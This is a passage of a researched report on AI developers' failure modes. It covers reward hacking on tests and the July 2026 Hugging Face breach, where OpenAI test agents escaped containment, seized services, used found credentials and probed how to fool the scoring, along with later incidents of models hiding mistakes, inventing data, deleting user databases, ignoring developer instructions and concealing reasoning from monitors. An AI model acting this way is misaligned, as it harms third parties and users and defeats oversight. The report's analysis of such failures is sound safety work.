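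The habit of cheating did not last long. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. But the gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the accepted cheat in any of its 84 runs. The same model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and in about 30% of runs on a benchmark that peralice helped to build. Because the cheating rate varied this much across tests of one model, it reflects the test as much as the model.

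### Test scores and approval compared

Training on test scores and training on approval differ in the details but have the same basic flaw. Anthropic has long treated sycophancy as part of the same wider problem as an AI that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by circling the checkpoints forever instead of finishing the race.

| | Training on approval | Training on test scores |
|---|---|---|
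| Who supplies the score | Users, paid raters or a model that predicts their ratings | A program that runs tests, or a model acting as judge |
| What the model can exploit | People's liking for praise and agreement | Gaps and mistakes in the tests |
| Whom it misleads | The person giving the rating | The developer, and later anyone who relies on the work |
| How the behaviour spreads | From risky advice to lying about bookings, in the simulations by Williams and colleagues | From one set of coding tasks to others, and in Anthropic's experiment to sabotage |

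The most important practical difference is how a developer can repair the score. METR suggests using detected cheats to find and fix flaws in the scoring program, rather than to punish the model. With the prime-number program, the developer could add hidden tests for numbers the model has never seen. A developer can't fix people's enjoyment of flattery, so they have to give people's ratings less weight or add another signal to offset them. Test scores are easier to repair for now, but Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

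The two kinds of training also overlap. When another AI model judges the answers, a model can learn to please the judge, much as it would learn to please a user. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that works out what its grader rewards and pursues that instead of what the designers intended. A harmless case reached ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI had trained a reward model to give the chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model unintentionally scored replies higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero reports that several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on them. The failure came from an attempt to make a product more appealing, though it involved neither user ratings nor a coding test.

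### Does reward hacking belong to research-led companies?

The goblins are one reason to doubt that reward hacking is a research-led failure. A stronger reason is that developers train commercial coding tools in the same way. MacDiarmid and colleagues even took the tasks in their experiment from the training of models that Anthropic sells. The resulting behavior also reaches paying customers. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which agents in real coding sessions often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

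Reward hacking can happen without reinforcement learning or an ambitious laboratory. In 2018, researchers found that a model trained to spot pneumonia had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, because some hospitals had more cases than others. In Vaid's experiments, released models with fixed weights cheated because of what they read in a shared file, which could happen to any customer who runs a team of agents. The evidence so far suggests that the signal determines the kind of failure, regardless of who uses it.

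Deployment-led and research-led developers may train their models in the same way but have different means of correcting cheating. A customer whose program breaks will complain, and METR notes that this gives developers a financial reason to reduce cheating. A research-led developer relies much more on its own tests, which the model has learned to beat. It also has reason to give its models the hardest problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed and cheating helps most. If it uses those models for its own research, the cheating could distort that research too. METR thinks safety research would suffer most, because progress on making AI more capable is easier to measure, for instance by how fast a program runs.

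This reply makes sense, but there is little evidence for it. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had customers and still cheated in at least half of Gray Swan's runs, so customer complaints are evidently not enough to prevent cheating. Customers also notice broken programs more readily than subtle shortcuts in programs that seem to work. No company without a product has published its models' cheating rates, so nobody can check whether those models cheat more. The closest evidence comes from models that companies test before release, such as the OpenAI models that broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for answers to a test.

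## OpenAI's test models and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Developers rarely publish much about failures in unreleased models, but this one affected another company, and OpenAI then published a long account and let outside researchers write another. The accounts show that staff noticed trouble several times over about eight weeks and let the work continue.

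### What the test was for

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests to find the upper limit of a model's ability and learn which safeguards a product will need. OpenAI's products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI switched these filters off because they would have kept the test from measuring the model's full ability, and it relied on the isolation of the test environment instead.

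Most of the activity came from a research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, accounted for roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model". A week later, it said it had never intended to release the prototype and had since deactivated it.

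The test was also extremely hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that some of those probably had no solution. The prototype rarely gave up on a task. Reward hacking is most useful to a model under these conditions, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

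### Four warnings

The agents were supposed to work alone, many of them without internet access. In May, during training runs for several research models, some agents found a way to leave messages for others and later a way to reach the internet, and OpenAI had four chances to notice this.

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
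| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded a shared service, which they turned out to control | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test runs and investigating |

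OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June, but a test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms now and then, and someone who traced an alarm to such a test might well have concluded that nothing was wrong. However, the responders had also found that agents were using the shared service to pass messages. By July, at least two groups of staff appear to have known about the messages, while the leaders handling the new incident did not. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how that happened.

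The resumption on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders had just learned that the agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to use, though no task required this. The responders treated this mainly as a software fault, closing the known flaws and reporting one to the vendor. The next day, the agents got back on the internet through a flaw nobody had known about.

The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's account of the company's timeline, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. Its staff acted quickly once they understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

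IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes its title from this record, and OpenAI concedes much of the point. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call staff in June needed a reason to stop the run, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, and knowing which test had caused the alert would not be enough.

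### Safeguards that products had and the test did not

OpenAI reviewed the incident to see what its product safeguards would have done. The filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This was expected, because the test consists of the kind of work they exist to block. When OpenAI ran the test again with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI checked. The system that now monitors models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

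These are OpenAI's own results, some of them preliminary, and all come from looking back at a failure it already understood. OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch this sort of behaviour, so the claim about an early alert may be optimistic. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. About 700 agents joined the attack, so if the reduction applied evenly, about seven would still have joined, and one agent that finds a way in can be enough if it can tell the others.

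OpenAI's reason for removing safeguards applies to the filters but not to the monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without changing what the test measured. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs, which it thought carried the most risk. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

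### Who was harmed

The agents affected Hugging Face most, running programs on dozens of its servers, obtaining internal credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloading four private collections of code. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used accounts belonging to four people or organisations on four other online services, and took over part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company.

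After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The breach did much less harm than the crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which ended in death. It alarmed people because of what agents with that much access could have done if their goal had been something other than a test score. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

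### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined the unauthorised exchange and together sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

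They also found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers that the test asked for. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scoring software would reject an answer obtained the wrong way. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it, rather than simply to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from this effort. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

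The investigation provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI as an organisation. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Most of what is known about the company's decisions in May, June and July therefore comes from the company itself. OpenAI could also remove anything not already public, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stand by the conclusions.

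Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found OpenAI's own report disappointing for its lack of reflection on decisions and safety culture (thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). One commenter on the investigation wanted inquiries more like those that follow plane crashes, with full access and editorial independence, and a law to require them if companies do not agree. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's requirements for a proper investigation of causes include staff interviews and searches of the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred before.

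### The disclosures of September

OpenAI's August report omitted some of its agents' activity. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). OpenAI's agents had been writing there since May, and the company had known for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

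That is a weak reason, since outsiders needed to know the number of similar episodes. OpenAI more or less accepted this, and on 16 September it published rules for reporting such behaviour and disclosed six more incidents. Any employee can now flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure. Simple cases should become public within six working days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other companies, have no fixed deadline, and the Hugging Face breach would have been one of these.

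The six incidents described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) were less dramatic. Models hid mistakes, made up missing data, uploaded files to public sites without asking, and passed answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. One unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' instructions. Kai Chen, who works on alignment at OpenAI, blamed both abilities that had grown faster than expected and "things internally that we can change".

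It emerged on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their instructions over the summer while gathering information from US government websites. In one case they used credentials they had found to reach data at the Department of Education, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies, and neither found that the agents had obtained anything that was not already public, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

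### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Besides the breach, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classifies as critical under its own rules.

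Outsiders had no way to check what the pause had achieved. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some people online suspected it was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The timing counts somewhat against these suspicions, because OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. But Sam Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the immediate commercial cost may have been small.

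The second pause, announced on 25 September, followed an incident five days earlier, when an agent in training got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and stopped training and testing its newest models, while ChatGPT continued to run as normal. The alert came much sooner than in July, when the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the decisive alert. However, the mechanism for shutting down the September agent failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

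On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence had been one of the causes of the July breach, so the company seems to have applied a lesson from an internal failure when it delayed the model.

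### What kind of failure it was

The breach seems to be part of a pattern. The same behavior had appeared in May and June, and it appeared again in September after weeks of new precautions. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe, and that may still be true. Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped and reached real systems, because the test environment at an outside partner had been set up wrongly. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta made a similar admission. Anthropic's rate was about one run in 47,000, but a rate that low is less reassuring when developers test at large scale, and the runs that led to the July breach launched tens of thousands of agents.

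Another view is that the breach was a by-product of releasing models, though there is evidence against this. OpenAI tests hacking ability largely because it has to decide which safeguards its products need, and a laboratory with no customers would have less reason to switch filters off to measure that ability. But OpenAI was already selling one of the two models and was never going to sell the other, and it also runs these tests on models that it only uses internally. The first signs came during training, without any release being involved, when an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note asking others for it.

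The online essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the breach to a failing of one company instead, and places it in a series that begins with GPT-4o's flattery. The two cases are similar failures of management. In April 2025 some testers had doubts, and in 2026 one team had seen the agents misbehave, but neither was enough to stop the work. Given the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's culture is probably not the whole explanation, though it may explain why so many warnings were not acted on.

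The breach can be seen as a failure typical of research settings because OpenAI had tools that would probably have caught or prevented much of it, but had put them on the products customers used. The breach also fits the prediction that research-led failures will be hidden. Outsiders found out because the agents attacked a company that was watching its own systems. In Anthropic's incidents, two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Reporting laws may not help much either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover an unreleased model. The breach fits much less well with the prediction that such failures will be sudden, because it built up for two months in front of people who could have stopped it.

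Research does not make such neglect inevitable. OpenAI caught the failures of its model for long-running tasks because it had limited and monitored the model's internal use. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable. Both groups can be right, since the security experts are talking about past failures and the researchers about future ones.

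The agents' conduct came more from training than from the setting. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the environment's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced them. Customers had a related problem with a finished product in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A business will complain the same day its database vanishes, whereas the agents inside OpenAI spent six days working their way into the company's research systems before an alert led anyone to them.

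## Powerful models kept inside the companies in 2026

Three months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning; Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests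 had run five million times without catching the flaw. A criminal with the same model could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them.

Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Their contracts limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic noted in its safety report that its policy on dangerous models did not require these restrictions. The company's leaders chose to impose them.

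### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message or website is genuine) designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for new standards and had survived two years of expert review.

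Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

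The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The team withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), written for the security company Entrust. Wetmore calls this encouraging because the competition exists to find such weaknesses early. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

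A second result is better evidence of hidden ability. Another researcher asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. At first the model made no attempt and replied that there was nothing to find. The researcher responded that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". The model then reorganised its search, and after a few more prompts it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic would have underestimated its own model. This is capability overhang in the sense of ability that nobody has drawn out, and the company's staff discovered it without a public release. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

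### How long the public waited

Anthropic's announcements make it possible to date each widening of access.

| Who could use a Mythos-class model | Start or announcement | Time since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February 2026 | |
| About 50 partner organisations | 7 April | 6 weeks |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 14 weeks |
| The public, as Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 15 weeks |

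Some partners had the model for several weeks before the April announcement, so the public waited about three and a half months for comparable general ability. GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude had each taken eight or nine months to reach the public.

But a month's delay now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a delay of three and a half months, and would grow by a factor of about 3.8 over nine months. Mythos Preview beat the trend, so Anthropic's staff may have been further ahead of its customers than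 these figures suggest.

They were not so far ahead of other companies' customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the same trend that spring, and by June Anthropic was listing it among the models anyone could use. In one AISI test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI's tests measure what a model can do, and OpenAI's filters may have kept ordinary customers from using all of GPT-5.5's capabilities. Even so, two companies reached this level at about the same time and released their models differently, which suggests that the jump came from the general pace of progress and had little to do with secrecy.

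Anthropic still has not given the general public the full hacking ability of its strongest models. Fable 5 passes questions about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these blocks removed, and Anthropic reserved it for vetted users. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

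The public release came quickly enough to raise doubts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later the company said it had them. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a general way around them in a short period of testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how soon the company had changed course. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June. Anthropic said it had deliberately made them too strict so that it could release sooner, which would mean that users had more questions blocked in exchange for an earlier release.

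Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Officials apparently believed that somebody had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Access returned at the end of June, according to Fortune (2026). The order was unusual because it restricted use inside the company as well as sales.

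### What Anthropic learned from using the model itself

Before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The review found no reason to stop, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Anthropic was most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a test.

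In rare cases the model did things it clearly was not allowed to do, and in even rarer cases it seemed to hide them. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions. Anthropic considers the final version its best-behaved model so far, but warns that a more capable model can do more damage in the rare cases when it misbehaves. The company also found mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its written reasoning too much.

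Anthropic's staff were in effect the model's first users, and the company corrected many of the problems they ran into before any outsider had access. Limited internal use can therefore teach a developer some of what a public release would, while exposing fewer people. Outsiders benefit much less, since they learned about these incidents at least six weeks after internal use began, from a report that Anthropic wrote.

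### Time for defenders

The best argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that its skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. By early June, the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Few of the partners were small organisations, but the partners maintain software that almost everyone runs, so a hospital outside the project also benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows.

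Such a head start ends when somebody publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, because users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A lag of four to seven months, counted from April, would end between August and November 2026, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jump so quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within six to twelve months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months.

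Defenders also have to use the time well. Finding flaws is now the easy part, and Anthropic says the slow steps are checking reports, passing them on and getting repairs to users. Delays at the last step can leave users open to attack, because browser makers often publish a repair in their source code before they send it to users. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs to Firefox into working attacks, which it did for six releases at about $1,000 each. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, developers and researchers will need tools of this kind, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

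The argument for Project Glasswing is fairly strong, but it supports giving a model to the right outsiders first. A company that keeps a model entirely to itself gives defenders at most a warning.

### The doubts of November

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go much further than staged access. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for whoever was monitoring it.

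The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees "many" means. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But parts of their account are public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The July breach also involved an unreleased model. Outsiders can measure the gap for Mythos Preview but not for the current models, because the companies have not said when staff began using them.

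Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under one version, customers could buy business or science products built on the models but couldn't access the models themselves. Others wanted to stop training new models. Some sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

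OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about the general point, because a model that hides its reasoning from monitors does so wherever it runs, and the July breach happened during internal tests. Internal models can also be stolen. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that a company can lose control of a model it never meant to publish, as Meta did when LLaMA leaked. Still, keeping a model internal removes one large risk, that millions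 of strangers will look for ways to misuse it. The employees who favour internal use and the spokesperson who warned against relying on it were partly talking about different dangers.

### The risks Apollo Research described

In April 2025, Apollo Research set out the case against relying on internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues. The paper starts from the premise that companies will use their most advanced systems before anyone else does, and that hardly any rules apply at that stage. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, by contrast, have to follow safety rules even if they never sell what they make.

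Its simplest concern is scrutiny, since an internal model gets only the tests its developer thinks of and pays for. OpenAI had eight weeks of warnings before the July breach, but only its own staff received them.

Apollo is more worried that a company will use its models to build better models. If this speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again, and outsiders see none of it. The company can then move far ahead of its rivals and of any government meant to supervise it. Suppose a company is six months ahead and its models double the pace of its research, while its rivals' pace stays the same. After a year, it has made two years' progress while they have made one, so its lead has grown to 18 months. Apollo fears that such a lead would give a few executives economic and perhaps political power that nobody had agreed to or could check.

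Anthropic's safety policy uses that same doubling, two years of progress in one, as a threshold. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It also said that such judgements increasingly rest on opinion, because the model gets nearly everything right on many of the tests that used to be conclusive.

No public evidence yet shows a company pulling away in the way Apollo describes. GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview, and downloadable models were about half a year behind. Apollo's mechanism depends on AI doing much of the research, so a small gap in spring 2026 is only mildly reassuring about later years.

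### Safe Superintelligence's plan

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. They argued that a company without products would be free from commercial pressure and could keep safety ahead of capability. If engagement corrupts training and launches cut testing short, such a company would avoid both problems.

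It also means the developer learns nothing from users. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever gave this drawback more weight than he had before. He still valued being out of the market race, but said the plan might change if the work took a long time, or because it was useful for people to see powerful AI at work. He compared AI with aeroplanes and the Linux operating system, which became safer largely because people used them, found faults and corrected them. He also thought people struggle to imagine very powerful AI and will take it seriously only when they see it.

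This is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, even though Sutskever had strong reasons to defend the opposite view. His examples are not entirely reassuring, though. Engineers learned from plane crashes because each crash did limited damage and investigators could study the wreckage. The method works only if people survive the failures, and Sutskever founded his company because he thought they might not survive a failure of superintelligence.

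### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed another way to move in steps. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would agree on a limit and have to show adequate safeguards before anyone went past it. A higher limit would then apply. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

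A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. With L as the average loss over a large body of text,

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gives 1/2 both times has a perplexity of 2. Limits on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

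Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures and calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right but prefers it to counting computing power, since much of developers' progress now comes from using computers more efficiently. A developer can also measure perplexity before deciding whether to release a model, so a limit on it would apply to internal models too.

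Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

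The last objection is the most serious. Nothing a developer does after pre-training changes perplexity, so a company that had reached the limit could keep strengthening its model through reinforcement learning. Models learned to cheat on coding tests during that stage, and OpenAI's agents learned to probe their surroundings. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore shift effort towards the riskier kind of training, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. Pachocki did propose combining loss with other measurements, and the scheme's value depends heavily on what those are. Each company would also decide for itself whether to commit.

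### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks of using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries. A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but several of the law's definitions of such incidents require a death or injury, so a breach like July's might not count.

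New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, takes effect at the same time, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits could give outsiders a regular look at internal use if the auditors examine it. Yearly audits can still miss a lot, because an assessment can go out of date even if the company doesn't train a new model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

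Companies can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Act's duties generally apply only if a company puts the model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes the code for a company's next chatbot is essential to a product.

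The American laws have a different gap. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence had raised 14 times that amount by August 2026, but money from investors is not revenue. A company that sells nothing could therefore build a very capable model and still avoid most of these rules.

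## Comparing developers directly

A single case, such as GPT-4o's flattery or the Hugging Face breach, can show how a failure happened, but only a comparison between developers can show whether a company that worked differently would have avoided it. If a company's approach matters, models from deployment-led companies should flatter people more, and models from research-led companies should cheat more on tests.

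### Six developers on three features

| Developer | Known training signals | Release | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users' ratings and choices between replies, as well as tests | Frequent, though it never meant to release the prototype behind most of the July 2026 breach | Subscriptions and business customers, with a move into advertising |
| Anthropic | Coding tasks that a program can mark, and safety training on chat replies | About 15 weeks after internal use began, for its Mythos-class models | Businesses and software developers |
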